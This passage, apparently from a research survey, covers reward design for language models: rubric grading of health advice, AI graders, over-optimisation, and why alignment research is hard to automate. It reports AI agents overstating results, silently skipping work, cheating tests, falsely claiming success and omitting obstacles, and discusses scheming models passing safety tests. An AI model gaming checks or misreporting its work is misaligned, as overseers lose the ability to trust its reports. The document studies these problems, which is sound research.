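|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Unguided rating | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a language model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by doctors | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a language model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer alone added 7.8 points to the unguided rating, a rubric alone added 8.1, and the two together added 12.0. Much of the benefit therefore came from telling the grader what each question required, whether through an answer or a rubric. The small difference between doctors' rubrics and the best model-written ones could be due to chance, since the standard error of a score on 1,000 conversations is roughly one point.

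The size of the gain also depended on the grader. When Gunjal and colleagues repeated the medical training with four graders, rubrics beat unguided ratings by 4.7 points when the grader was the smallest, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but by only 0.1 with the 14-billion-parameter version. With GPT-4o-mini the gain was 2.6 points, or about 10%, so a gain of 31% is not typical.

As noted earlier, averaging many criteria can cancel errors as well as useful differences. Suppose a rubric has 11 equally weighted criteria, and the grader misjudges each one with probability 0.15. A reply that truly meets a share f of them has an expected score of 0.15 + 0.7f, so differences between replies shrink by 30%. The mistakes also add random variation with a standard deviation of √(0.15 · 0.85 / 11), or about 0.11. If the true shares have a standard deviation of 0.2, the correlation between the grader's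 scores and a perfect grading is

0.14 / √(0.14² + 0.11²) ≈ 0.79

That is enough to rank about 79% of pairs correctly, by the earlier conversion. But even perfect grading against the rubric could misjudge the true quality of the advice.

GPT-4o-mini graded responses both in training and on the HealthBench test, so a policy could have gained points by learning what this grader accepts. GPQA-Diamond avoids this problem because it has known answers, but the improvement there came from training with the science rubrics, and the medical gain has no comparable check.

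### Graders that reason before scoring

Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, trained policies with a grader that, like the judges of Su and colleagues, writes out its reasoning before giving a score. They regard rubrics as a special case of this approach, since a grader that reasons can work out suitable criteria.

The researchers first used reinforcement learning to train the grader, Qwen3-32B, on 18,774 examples. It judged solutions written by the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the policy they planned to improve, and received a reward whenever its judgment matched a label from the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. They then trained the policy on 3,000 mathematics problems with answers that a simple program can't reliably check, such as complicated formulas. They tested the trained policy on five mathematics competitions with numerical answers and on physics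 problems whose answers are hard to check.

| Source of the reward | Reference answer | Competition mathematics | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 35.2 | 15.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | No | 36.0 | 16.9 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | No | 36.1 | 16.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning | No | 38.8 | 17.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | No | 41.9 | 16.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning and trained to judge | No | 43.4 | 18.8 |
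| Rule-based verifier | Yes | 35.7 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning and trained to judge | Yes | 43.2 | 19.4 |

Without reference answers, the trained grader beat the best ordinary reward model by 7.3 points in mathematics and 1.8 in physics. Its size explains part of the lead, but Qwen3-1.7B grading its own solutions also beat reward models several times larger. On problems that were easy to check, a rule-based verifier worked better, and the policy reached 39.6 in mathematics, still below what the trained grader achieved with harder problems and no answers.

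Training the grader on the policy's own solutions mattered. Policies trained with graders that had learned from other models' solutions scored 41.1 and 40.4 in mathematics, slightly below the 41.9 reached with a grader that had no special training.

Aggarwal and colleagues did not test health advice, but they did test open-ended requests, using Qwen3-1.7B to compare its own replies in pairs. The advantage there was less consistent. It led the Skywork reward model by 43.9% to 43.0% on AlpacaEval 2 after adjusting for length, but another ordinary reward model did slightly better in creative writing. Their strongest grader also learned from labels marking answers as correct or incorrect, which another model could supply for mathematics. For health advice, doctors would have to supply the labels or the criteria behind them.

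### Health scores from 2025 to late 2026

Scores on HealthBench rose quickly before rubric training became common. In OpenAI's original results, GPT-4o scored 32% and the reasoning model o3 scored 60%. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) notes that leading models had doubled their average score within a year, but their worst-case performance was a third lower. They remained unreliable at recognising emergencies and asking for missing information. On the 1,000 hardest conversations, o3 scored 32% and GPT-5 scored 46%, but the later GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 scored 40% and 42%.

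Developers now also use HealthBench Professional, which *InclusionMed* (2026) describes as 525 cases built around clinicians' own questions. Its scores aren't comparable with those of the original test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement from September 2026, gives these results:

| Model | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5% |
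| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.1% |

OpenAI tested the Claude models itself and graded their answers with its own GPT-5.4. When Fable 5.1 refused a question, OpenAI used an answer from Opus 5 instead, which may explain some of the drop from Fable 5.

From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the health score rose by 2.9 points. Over the same step, scores rose by 20.6 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, but by only 1.4 on DeepSWE, a software engineering test. Coding scores therefore did not consistently rise faster than the health score, and points on different tests are not equivalent.

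Some evidence of better advice comes from doctors' ratings rather than an AI grader. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports a comparison in which doctors wrote replies with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Other doctors then compared these with models' replies, reviewing 3,500 in all. They rated GPT-5.5 Instant above both the doctors and older models, and found that it missed fewer warning signs. In automated monitoring of real health conversations, the share of replies with a possible factual problem also fell by 71% in two months. In November 2026, OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* announced further improvements to clinical answers.

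OpenAI credits these gains to advances in its models and to the work of doctors, who have reviewed more than 700,000 example replies. The doctors' feedback informs how ChatGPT responds and is turned into rubrics that help researchers measure answers, but OpenAI does not say that it used the rubrics as a reward in training. The only direct evidence here that rubric rewards improve health scores comes from Gunjal and colleagues' small model.

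### What a rubric can miss

A reply can meet every criterion and still be dangerous. If the full reply to the woman with diabetes also told her to skip her insulin whenever she felt ill, no criterion in the example would specifically forbid it. The grader might or might not count the advice as invented information and deduct 8 points. Illness often raises blood sugar, so following this advice could seriously harm her.

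Models have trouble predicting such errors when they write rubrics. When Gunjal and colleagues removed every pitfall criterion from their HealthBench rubrics, the trained policy's score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that writing useful pitfall criteria requires knowing how a model is likely to fail, which often takes a human expert. They also found that rubrics helped graders, especially small ones, tell doctor-approved answers from deliberately worsened copies. But they had excluded copies with dangerous advice, so the test did not cover the most serious mistakes.

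Graders can also give credit to a reply that mentions the right advice but gets the details wrong. A rubric for the question about stopping sertraline might include "advises reducing the dose gradually". A reply that recommends halving the dose each day for three days arguably meets this criterion, although reductions normally take weeks. A more exact criterion would catch the error, but only if the doctors writing the rubric thought to include it.

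Long answers have an advantage because they can cover more criteria. In OpenAI's original study, doctors who wrote replies without AI scored 13%, below even GPT-3.5 Turbo at 16%. The doctors probably scored lower because they wrote short replies and lost points for whatever they left out, not because they gave worse medical advice.

The choice of grader also changes the scores. Inspect Evals reran the test with GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-4.1 as the grader. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 16% to 22%, GPT-4o's stayed at 32%, and o3's fell from 60% to about 51%, although the o3 run used only 250 conversations. Random grading errors would produce this pattern, because they pull scores towards the middle. In training, they would bring the rewards for different answers closer together.

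Doctors also disagree with one another. HealthBench has a subset of 3,671 conversations graded only on 34 important behaviours about which doctors strongly agreed. Even on this subset, OpenAI's o1 failed 8% of criteria when graded by the original grader and 20% when graded by GPT-4o-mini. Restricting a reward to points of agreement would make it more reliable but leave out the questions on which good doctors differ. Correct advice can also depend on the country. *ClinConsensus* adds criteria for Chinese clinical practice, which HealthBench does not cover.

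### Over-optimising a rubric

Training hard on a rubric with any of these weaknesses could lead to the over-optimisation described earlier. Gunjal and colleagues could not have detected this in their medical runs, because they had no measure of advice quality apart from rubric scores. A reasonable-sounding rubric can teach a model an unwanted habit, as when rubrics for supportiveness made Llama 3.2 3B more sycophantic.

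Aggarwal and colleagues found that training with a fairly accurate grader can make a model worse at mathematics. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on problems with complex answers, using different models to compare each answer with a reference. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with human judges in 95% of 168 disputed cases, and training with it raised the policy's average score from 13.3 to 31.8. A specialised verifier with 1.5 billion parameters agreed in 83% of cases, but training with it lowered the average to 9.5. Agreement with human judges does not fully explain these results. A rule-based checker agreed with them in only 6% of the same cases, which the team had selected because the checker disagreed with another grader, yet training with it still raised the average to 16.3.

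Benchmark designers have responded to some of these problems. HealthBench Professional adjusts its scores for length, which reduces the benefit of padding. *ClinConsensus* gives each case 30 criteria and awards no credit below a threshold set with doctors' help, so a reply can't earn points with just a few easy remarks. It also adds a second grader, trained under doctors' supervision. If such a threshold were used in a training reward, though, a weak policy would have nothing to learn from whenever all its replies fell below it.

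Another option is to combine rubrics with verifiers. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work that used verifiable rewards for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones, which worked better than either alone. In health, a program could check a dose calculation while a grader used a rubric to score the explanation.

That would not settle how much each criterion should count. Gunjal and colleagues' instructions for writing rubrics define an essential criterion as one whose absence makes the response invalid, but under their weighted sum, missing one only lowers the reward. Enforcing the definition would give a reward of zero to the bicarbonate overdose, but also to the short, safe reply, because it omits the formula, which the rubric also marks as essential. A doctor revising the rubric would probably keep the dose marked as essential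 but not the formula.

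## Safety research and strategy, where good answers are hard to recognise

In AI safety research, experts often disagree about what a good answer looks like, whereas doctors can write down in advance what a good reply about insulin should contain. The event that would prove a safety answer wrong could also be a disaster. Even so, a leading proposal is to have AI agents do more and more of this research. If training mainly improves skills with clean rewards, agents could become good at making AI more capable well before they become good at judging whether it is safe.

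Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute set out this concern in detail in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They focus on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend.

### How unnoticed errors could build up

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which one generation of agents works with human researchers to study the next generation and produce an overall safety assessment. This assessment estimates the probability that the new model is not scheming, meaning that it is not covertly pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys the new model, which then helps to assess its own successor. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the assessment could be badly wrong even if the agents doing the research are not trying to sabotage it.

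Research tasks range from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, but some are still easy to train on. For example, people can tell whether a picture contains a bus even if they can't say how they know. The problem is hard-to-supervise tasks, which have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is also systematically flawed.

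Suppose a developer wants to know whether its next model will be honest. An agent can write a program that runs the model on 2,000 test questions, and a reviewer can check that the program works. Someone then has to decide whether honest answers in the test make honesty likely in deployment, where the stakes and the incentives to lie may differ. Bowkis and colleagues count this inference, from a measurable proxy to the property that matters, among the most important hard-to-supervise tasks.

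Another is combining evidence from studies that could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose that researchers initially put the probability of scheming at 20%, and that a model which isn't scheming is twice as likely to pass each of ten tests as one which is. If the model passes all ten and the tests are independent, the odds of scheming fall by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the probability drops to about 0.02%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten tests rest on a false assumption, in which case a scheming model passes them as easily as any other. The odds are then multiplied by

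0.9/1,024 + 0.1 ≈ 0.101

and the probability of scheming is about 2.5%, a hundred times higher. Further tests that share the assumption would barely lower it, because the 0.1 would remain. An assessment can therefore be far too confident even if every study in it is sound on its own terms.

Flawed judgement becomes a flawed reward when people rate agents' research and developers train on the ratings. The mistakes that survive training will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. The tilt used earlier gives an idea of the effect. Suppose that 60% of an agent's reports are correct, 30% contain a mistake that reviewers notice and 10% contain a mistake that they miss. Reviewers give a report 0 if they notice a mistake and 1 otherwise.

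| Strength of tilt, λ | Correct | Mistake noticed | Mistake missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 81% | 5% | 14% |
| 20 | 86% | 0% | 14% |

Training makes the reports better overall, since the share with mistakes falls from 40% to 14%. But reviewers would have caught three-quarters of the mistakes before training and almost none of those that remain after it. The outcome is much worse if the mistakes reviewers miss also make a report slightly more convincing. If those reports scored 1.2 instead of 1, a tilt of 20 would raise their share to 90%.

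Bowkis and colleagues give further reasons why agents' errors may be harder to find than people's. Agents make mistakes that a human researcher wouldn't, such as giving a test file a name that tells the model what the test is for. Copies of one model share weights and training data, so they are likely to make the same errors. Agents can also produce more work than people have time to review, and some of their arguments may eventually be too difficult for people to follow.

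Human scientists have the same weaknesses of judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues point out that such correction works well where hypotheses are easy to test and less well in fields such as psychology. In alignment it could come too late, because an overoptimistic assessment might lead a developer to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must perform hard-to-supervise tasks reliably the first time, and that training on human approval won't achieve this.

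The argument is most persuasive for a late stage of automation, when agents choose the research directions and write the safety assessments. In the early stage that Bowkis and colleagues describe, people still make most of those judgements, while agents write code, run tests and optimise the measures they are given. The argument also includes no measurement of how often reviewers miss serious errors in agents' safety research, which remains an open question.

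### Feedback that is dangerous to collect

Research on AI capabilities also has fuzzy tasks, such as choosing a promising idea. In an internal note, *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Griffin (2026) explains why these may be less of an obstacle than the fuzzy tasks in safety research. Researchers can often choose between direct feedback and safe feedback. For example, giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works, but a patient may die before the result is known. Testing it in a petri dish is safe but may not predict what happens in a patient.

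In capabilities research, good ideas eventually lead to better benchmark scores. Even a document about company culture, which is hard to judge by reading, might be judged by the company's later profits. This feedback can be slow and sparse, but a developer can collect it fairly safely. Griffin means only that measuring the resulting AI's performance is not what makes it dangerous, and the AI may still be unsafe for other reasons.

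The most direct way to test whether a superintelligent system is aligned would be to deploy it and see whether a catastrophe follows. Griffin calls such tasks "unsafe to verify". Rewarding research that looks good to human evaluators is safer, but it brings back the problem of mistakes they can't see. If capabilities research continues to get better feedback than alignment research as AI systems improve one another, alignment research could fall behind even if its problems were solvable in principle.

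Researchers can check the results of much safety work. OpenAI could measure flattery in GPT-4o, withdraw the model and test whether later versions flattered less. A developer can also check whether a current model refuses dangerous requests. Answers become hard to check when researchers use such results to predict the behaviour of a much more capable system whose failure nobody could reverse. Griffin considers it an open question whether alignment has enough tasks with reasonably safe and direct feedback.

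### Reports that make the work look better than it is

Agents already produce some of the misleading work that Bowkis and colleagues fear, although people can still catch much of it. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt reported that models exaggerated what they had done, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished. Greenblatt had worked mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on difficult projects that ran unsupervised for a long time. This behaviour appeared mainly on large or difficult tasks that were not ordinary software engineering and that a program couldn't easily check.

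When Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published experiment and try some variations, it often skipped substantial parts without saying so. Models that had skipped work usually admitted it at once when he asked them directly. A second copy of the model could review the work reasonably well in simple cases, but on harder projects its rating could be a poor guide to real progress, partly because runs that overstated their results looked better despite achieving less.

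Greenblatt suspects that the main cause is how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during reinforcement learning. If the grading process can't detect whether a task is finished, it may reward a response for looking finished. But the tasks were also unusually long and difficult, so these observations can't separate the effect of the reward from other causes. Greenblatt is unsure how much of the behaviour would remain if developers fixed the rewards in their existing training tasks.

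He thought that overselling did only modestly more harm to safety work than to capabilities work at the time, but expected the difference to grow as companies fixed the failures that cost them money. He saw about a 70% chance that the specific behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year. He thought something similar would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking the work is nearly as hard as doing it.

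Models also give misleading reports in programming, where automatic tests are available. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own results on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Tests score the program but not the message that accompanies it, so training can reward working code reliably while rewarding honest reporting only weakly.

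In its November 2026 announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that the two models behaved improperly less often than GPT-6 Astra in simulated office work. In two other tests, however, they were more likely to leave out an obstacle that had stopped them, such as a missing file. Adding instructions to Codex, the company's coding agent, made these omissions much rarer. The models were evidently able to report the obstacles, but this doesn't show whether a training reward had taught them not to.

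### How well agents do AI research

The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on agents inside the company, do not show agents doing best at the most checkable parts of research, which we would expect if checkable rewards alone decided what agents learn. According to the main estimates, given in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the share of tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

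AI agents had a 79% success rate at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. A program can test properties of that code such as its output and speed, whereas monitoring can require judging whether a training run looks healthy. The tasks probably also differ in difficulty, so their success rates are weak evidence about rewards. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI still describes humans as central to AI development.

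In an experiment by the research group Epoch AI, a numerical target was not enough for agents to make a discovery. The group asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way of training language models (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each agent had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. The group compared the agents' work with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human-developed method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the paper that introduced this method.

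On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% when adjusted for time. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both agents still wrote reports that implied success, inflating their results and presenting existing ideas as more original than they were. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, didn't fully match the human method either, even though they had probably learned about it in training.

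This was capabilities research with a measurable outcome, so a lack of clean feedback during the work can't explain the failure. The misleading reports also show that a task can be checkable in one respect and hard to check in another. Owen and Bye could compare the trained models' scores, but researchers had to examine the agents' work closely to judge whether an idea was new and had caused an improvement. The experiment covered only one human invention and provides little evidence about which training rewards would have helped.

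Agents did much better at choosing experiments in *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026). *TasteVal* tested 20 models on eight research tasks, including choosing pretraining data, modelling human preferences and making models resist harmful prompts. The model under test decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a fixed agent, Opus 4.8, wrote the code. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each task was the baseline.

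The main measure is a compute multiplier. If the best expert reaches a score after 40 hours of computing and a model reaches it after 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only about every 15 months.

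Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks that were easy to verify. Scoring usually took less than ten minutes and varied little from one run to the next. To find out how much this helped, they hid the scoring method and the scores for four of the tasks:

| Model | Multiplier with scores visible | Multiplier with scores hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |

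Both multipliers fell by about half or slightly more, but with only four tasks neither drop was statistically significant. The experts had worked with visible scores, so the figures in the last column probably understate how the models would compare with people under equal conditions. Without a score, both models nearly always built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often based these on suitable public data, while Opus 4.5 mostly drew them from its own training data, and its tests often predicted the real result poorly.

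Hiding the scores changed the feedback the models received while working, but not the rewards they had been trained on. The results therefore suggest that agents work better with a clear measure of progress, but do not show that such measures caused the skill to develop. Jaffe and Sherburn note that companies may not yet be training directly for experimental judgement, in which case it may have improved as a side effect of other training.

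The same study found weaknesses in judgement. The strongest human researchers measured how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance. None of 540 labelled submissions from models contained a component new to the literature, but none of the human submissions did either, so on this evidence the models were no less original than people working within the same limits.

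Some of the TasteVal tasks, such as making a model resist harmful prompts, are safety research with a clear score, so the division between easy and hard feedback doesn't match the division between capabilities and safety. More recent evaluations may also quickly change these conclusions. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities were becoming harder to measure as they improved.

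### Grading arguments instead of conclusions

Many questions in safety strategy can't be settled by experiment any time soon. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses "conceptual research" for work that experiments and formal methods can't easily evaluate. One such question is whether slower AI development would reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Experts may never agree on the answer but still agree that a particular argument is bad.

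*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to test models. Its main dataset has 560 short texts that defend a position and 1,461 arguments against them, on subjects including philosophy, decision theory and AI risk. Experts rated the arguments using a detailed rubric, and a model scores well if its ratings match theirs. This test makes up 60% of the index. A test of whether a model's opinions are logically consistent and a test of decision theory make up 20% each.

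Human ratings contain noise, so even an ideal judge would score only about 85 on the first test. It could score 100 on the other two, which makes the practical maximum 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 100 = 91. The best model in August 2026, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, with no sign of levelling off. On the decision theory questions, which do have correct answers, Fable 5 was already right 98% of the time.

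Models are therefore improving at some conceptual tasks even without an obvious verifier. But one researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all the arguments, so the index partly measures agreement with Cooper's judgement. It also tests whether models can recognise a good argument, which may be easier than producing one. Cooper and colleagues think that models are usually worse at tasks that can't be verified. They quote the evaluation group METR, which found that agents had worse judgement than human experts but were exceptionally strong on problems where "progress is cheap to verify".

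Expert ratings can also be used to train a grader. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes training Qwen3.6-27B to bring its ratings, from 0 to 9, closer to the experts'. On arguments left out of training, this closed about half the gap between the original model and the much stronger Opus 4.8. A longer run on one part of the data reduced errors further.

The grader improved mostly at recognising bad arguments, particularly those written by AI. Before training, it gave near-perfect ratings to 29% of the worst AI-written arguments but only 10% of the worst human-written ones. After training, it gave none of the worst arguments of either kind a near-perfect rating. This fits the concern that AI can write unsound work that looks good to a reviewer. However, the dataset exaggerates the effect. Its creators used AI judges to choose which AI-written arguments to include, so the bad ones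 tended to be those that such judges overrate.

The grader kept its advantage when the researchers reworded the arguments, so it had not simply memorised the style of the originals. They have not yet trained a policy on its ratings, and they expect reward hacking to be a major problem when someone does.

### Whether to improve these skills on purpose

In 2026 safety researchers disagreed about whether to make models better at philosophy and conceptual safety work. Cooper and colleagues argue that once AI can do such work as well as human experts, its output could far exceed what people produce without it. Whether society deals with the risks in time may then depend on how early AI reaches that level relative to when dangerous capabilities arrive. Supporters of improving models in these areas propose collecting expert ratings, recording philosophers' discussions for use as training data, writing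 better tests and tuning AI graders.

Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* points out that people know many things they can't directly verify, such as that stars continue to exist after they move beyond the visible universe. A model might likewise learn to reason well about questions that no one can check. This doesn't supply a reward for training, but it suggests that progress needn't depend on direct verification.

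Critics reply that the same skills would also speed up capabilities research. Designing a new kind of model also requires vague, open-ended reasoning, and current agents are unreliable at it. A method that draws out better philosophical reasoning might work equally well for inventing training techniques. The prompt "let's think step by step" is a precedent, since it began as a simple way to get better answers and helped inspire models trained to reason at length. Faster progress would leave less time for projects that AI can't easily speed up, such as persuading governments to agree to a pause.

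Supporters answer that companies already invest so heavily in AI research skills that a few outside datasets would add little. They also think the methods would be most useful where other methods fail. In mathematics and much of AI research, a verifier can pick out a rare brilliant idea from a huge number of attempts, so developers have less need for graders trained on expert opinion. Moral philosophy has no such verifier, so a dataset of ethical arguments might improve a model's ethics without making it noticeably better at designing chips or training runs.

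The transfer experiments described earlier show that some skills do need their own data, but they covered only tasks with checkable answers, so they can't show how far philosophical training would transfer to other tasks. Supporters also acknowledge a risk they consider more serious, which is that better reasoning could help a model find weaknesses in the measures that keep it under control, a skill companies are not otherwise trying to teach.

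Another objection is that the main bottleneck is trust, not competence. People need to trust an AI before they can hand over research they can't check, and current models can be sycophantic or dishonest. More capable models may become good at conceptual work anyway. On this view, researchers should work directly on making models trustworthy.

The best reply is that models can be useful long before anyone fully trusts them. Opus 5.5 helps much more with alignment experiments than Opus 4.1 did, and better conceptual skills could bring similar benefits if models stay about as well behaved as they are now. Some work on trustworthiness, such as making AI graders harder to exploit, also resembles ordinary capabilities work. This reply is convincing when people can still review the results, but weaker when they can't, because a more competent agent may also be better at writing unsound arguments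 that people accept.

### Training on easier tasks, or improving the judgement

Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to train agents for hard-to-supervise tasks. One is generalisation, where developers train agents on related tasks that are easier to grade and hope that the skill carries over. The other is scalable oversight, a set of methods that help people reliably judge work they couldn't otherwise assess.

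A developer might want an agent to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. No one can grade the design with confidence, but a program can grade the agent's predictions of how existing honesty tests will turn out. To predict well, the agent might have to learn what makes models behave honestly, and that knowledge could generalise to designing new tests.

Agents can already learn to predict the results of experiments to some extent. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 machine learning experiments from a description of each and the results of earlier ones. Models closed about half of the gap between the accuracy of simply guessing that the next score will equal the last and the best accuracy that random variation allows. But these experiments had clear scores, so the result doesn't show that the skill would carry over to questions about a model's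 honesty.

The uncertainty is hard to remove because measuring generalisation requires a way to grade the intended task. If existing honesty tests miss ways a more capable model might deceive people, an agent could predict every result correctly and still design a bad experiment. The tests therefore limit what rewards based on them can teach. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that reinforcement learning on an ever wider range of checkable tasks will improve judgement generally, as some people expect. They argue that models became good at writing, a common example of a fuzzy skill, because people can judge writing well enough to provide a useful reward.

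They suggest two ways to make generalisation more dependable. Researchers could develop a theory that predicts which skills will carry over to the hard task, so they wouldn't need to grade it. Or they could find a better way to grade it, which is the aim of scalable oversight.

Most scalable oversight methods break a hard question into easier ones. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue about a claim, and a person might need to judge only the step their disagreement depends on. A safety assessment could also be split into smaller questions about particular experiments. This resembles using rubrics to grade health advice, but developers can ask doctors which criteria matter for health advice and have no equally simple way to find out which matter for safety.

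Some of the smaller questions will still be matters of judgement. For example, how much an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model reveals about the next large model depends on how similar the two are, and experts may disagree about that. Bowkis and colleagues think breaking up the question can still help as long as the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but they don't know how often that is true in alignment research.

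The answers must also be combined. Debate was designed for arguments in which each step follows logically from the last, but a safety assessment combines uncertain pieces of evidence that may share an assumption. In the earlier example, people could judge all ten tests correctly and still be overconfident by a factor of a hundred. One proposed remedy is for an agent to replace a large body of research with a few new studies that preserve as much of its information as possible. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from those studies alone, and its accuracy would measure how much information they had preserved. People would then have fewer studies to check and fewer connections between them to consider.

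Bowkis and colleagues recommend trying such methods first on problems with known answers. Experts could set tasks they can judge but non-experts can't, and researchers could measure how much a method improves the non-experts' judgement. Completed research that a model hasn't seen could serve the same purpose. These trials could identify methods that fail, but a method that helps non-experts reach an expert's answer might not help experts with a question none of them can answer.

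## Repairing the weaker domain: separate reward models and balanced training

Nobody yet has a trustworthy reward for safety strategy. Developers more often face a milder problem, where every domain has a usable reward but one reward is less accurate than the others or has less influence on the policy. They can improve the scores or change how strongly each domain's scores affect training. An early example of the first approach is Meta's Llama 2-Chat, a family of open chat models released in July 2023.

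### Llama 2's two reward models

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's technical report, notes that helpfulness and safety sometimes conflict. For example, detailed instructions for making a bomb could count as helpful but are unsafe. A single reward model would have to identify the better response and distinguish hostile prompts from innocent ones, which Meta thought might interfere with its training. Meta therefore trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and gave its human raters different guidelines for each. The raters compared more than 1.4 million pairs of responses.

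The two models still shared some data. About a tenth of the safety model's training data concerned helpfulness, which made it more accurate on pairs where both responses were safe. About half of the helpfulness model's data came from safety comparisons and public datasets. The table shows how often each model agreed with the raters, in percent.

| Reward model | Helpfulness test | Safety test |
|---|---|---|
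| Helpfulness | 63.2 | 62.8 |
| Safety | 56.2 | 64.5 |

Each reward model was more accurate than the other in its own domain, by 7.0 points in helpfulness but only 1.7 in safety. The accuracies are low partly because raters considered many pairs almost equal. When raters called one response "significantly better", the safety model scored that response higher 94.3% of the time on the safety test, and the helpfulness model did so 80.7% of the time on the helpfulness test. The 7.0 and 1.7 point gaps compare the two models with each other, so they don't show how well a single reward model trained on all the data would have done.

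The policy needs one reward, so Meta combined the two scores, which both run from 0 to 1. If S is the safety score and H is the helpfulness score, the reward is

- S, if Meta had tagged the prompt as one that might elicit an unsafe response, or if S is below 0.15;
- H, in every other case.

On Meta's safety test, 89% of the responses that scored below 0.15 were unsafe. But 45% of the unsafe responses scored higher, so that cutoff would have missed them on untagged prompts.

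The question about stopping sertraline shows how the rule works. The scores here are invented.

| Reply | S | H | Reward if untagged | Reward if tagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how to reduce the dose with a doctor's help | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Only says to ask a doctor | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Warmly says to stop today | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

If the prompt has no tag, the careful reply gets the highest reward. The permissive reply has the best helpfulness score, but its safety score is below 0.15, so the rule uses the safety score instead. If Meta had tagged the prompt, helpfulness would not count and the vague reply would get the highest reward. The rule also depends on the safety model giving dangerous replies low scores. If it had given the permissive reply 0.20 instead of 0.10, that reply's reward on an untagged prompt would have been 0.85, the highest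 of the three.

Before training, Meta converted each reward R to ln(R/(1 − R)) and standardised the results. The conversion turns the untagged rewards of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 into 0.41, −0.85 and −2.20. According to *Llama 2*, this made training more stable and kept the rewards in proportion to the drift penalty.

### Merging in a specialist

A separate reward model needs comparisons from its own domain, and in specialist subjects only experts can supply them. Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DogeRM*, tried to borrow the expertise from an existing language model instead. Anyone can download models that other people have fine-tuned on mathematics. If such a model and a reward model both started from the same pretrained model, their weights correspond one to one, and a developer can average them:

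merged weights = 0.35 × mathematics model + 0.65 × reward model

The merged model keeps the reward model's final layer, which produces the score. Merging requires no further training, though Lin and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples from the target domain to choose the proportions.

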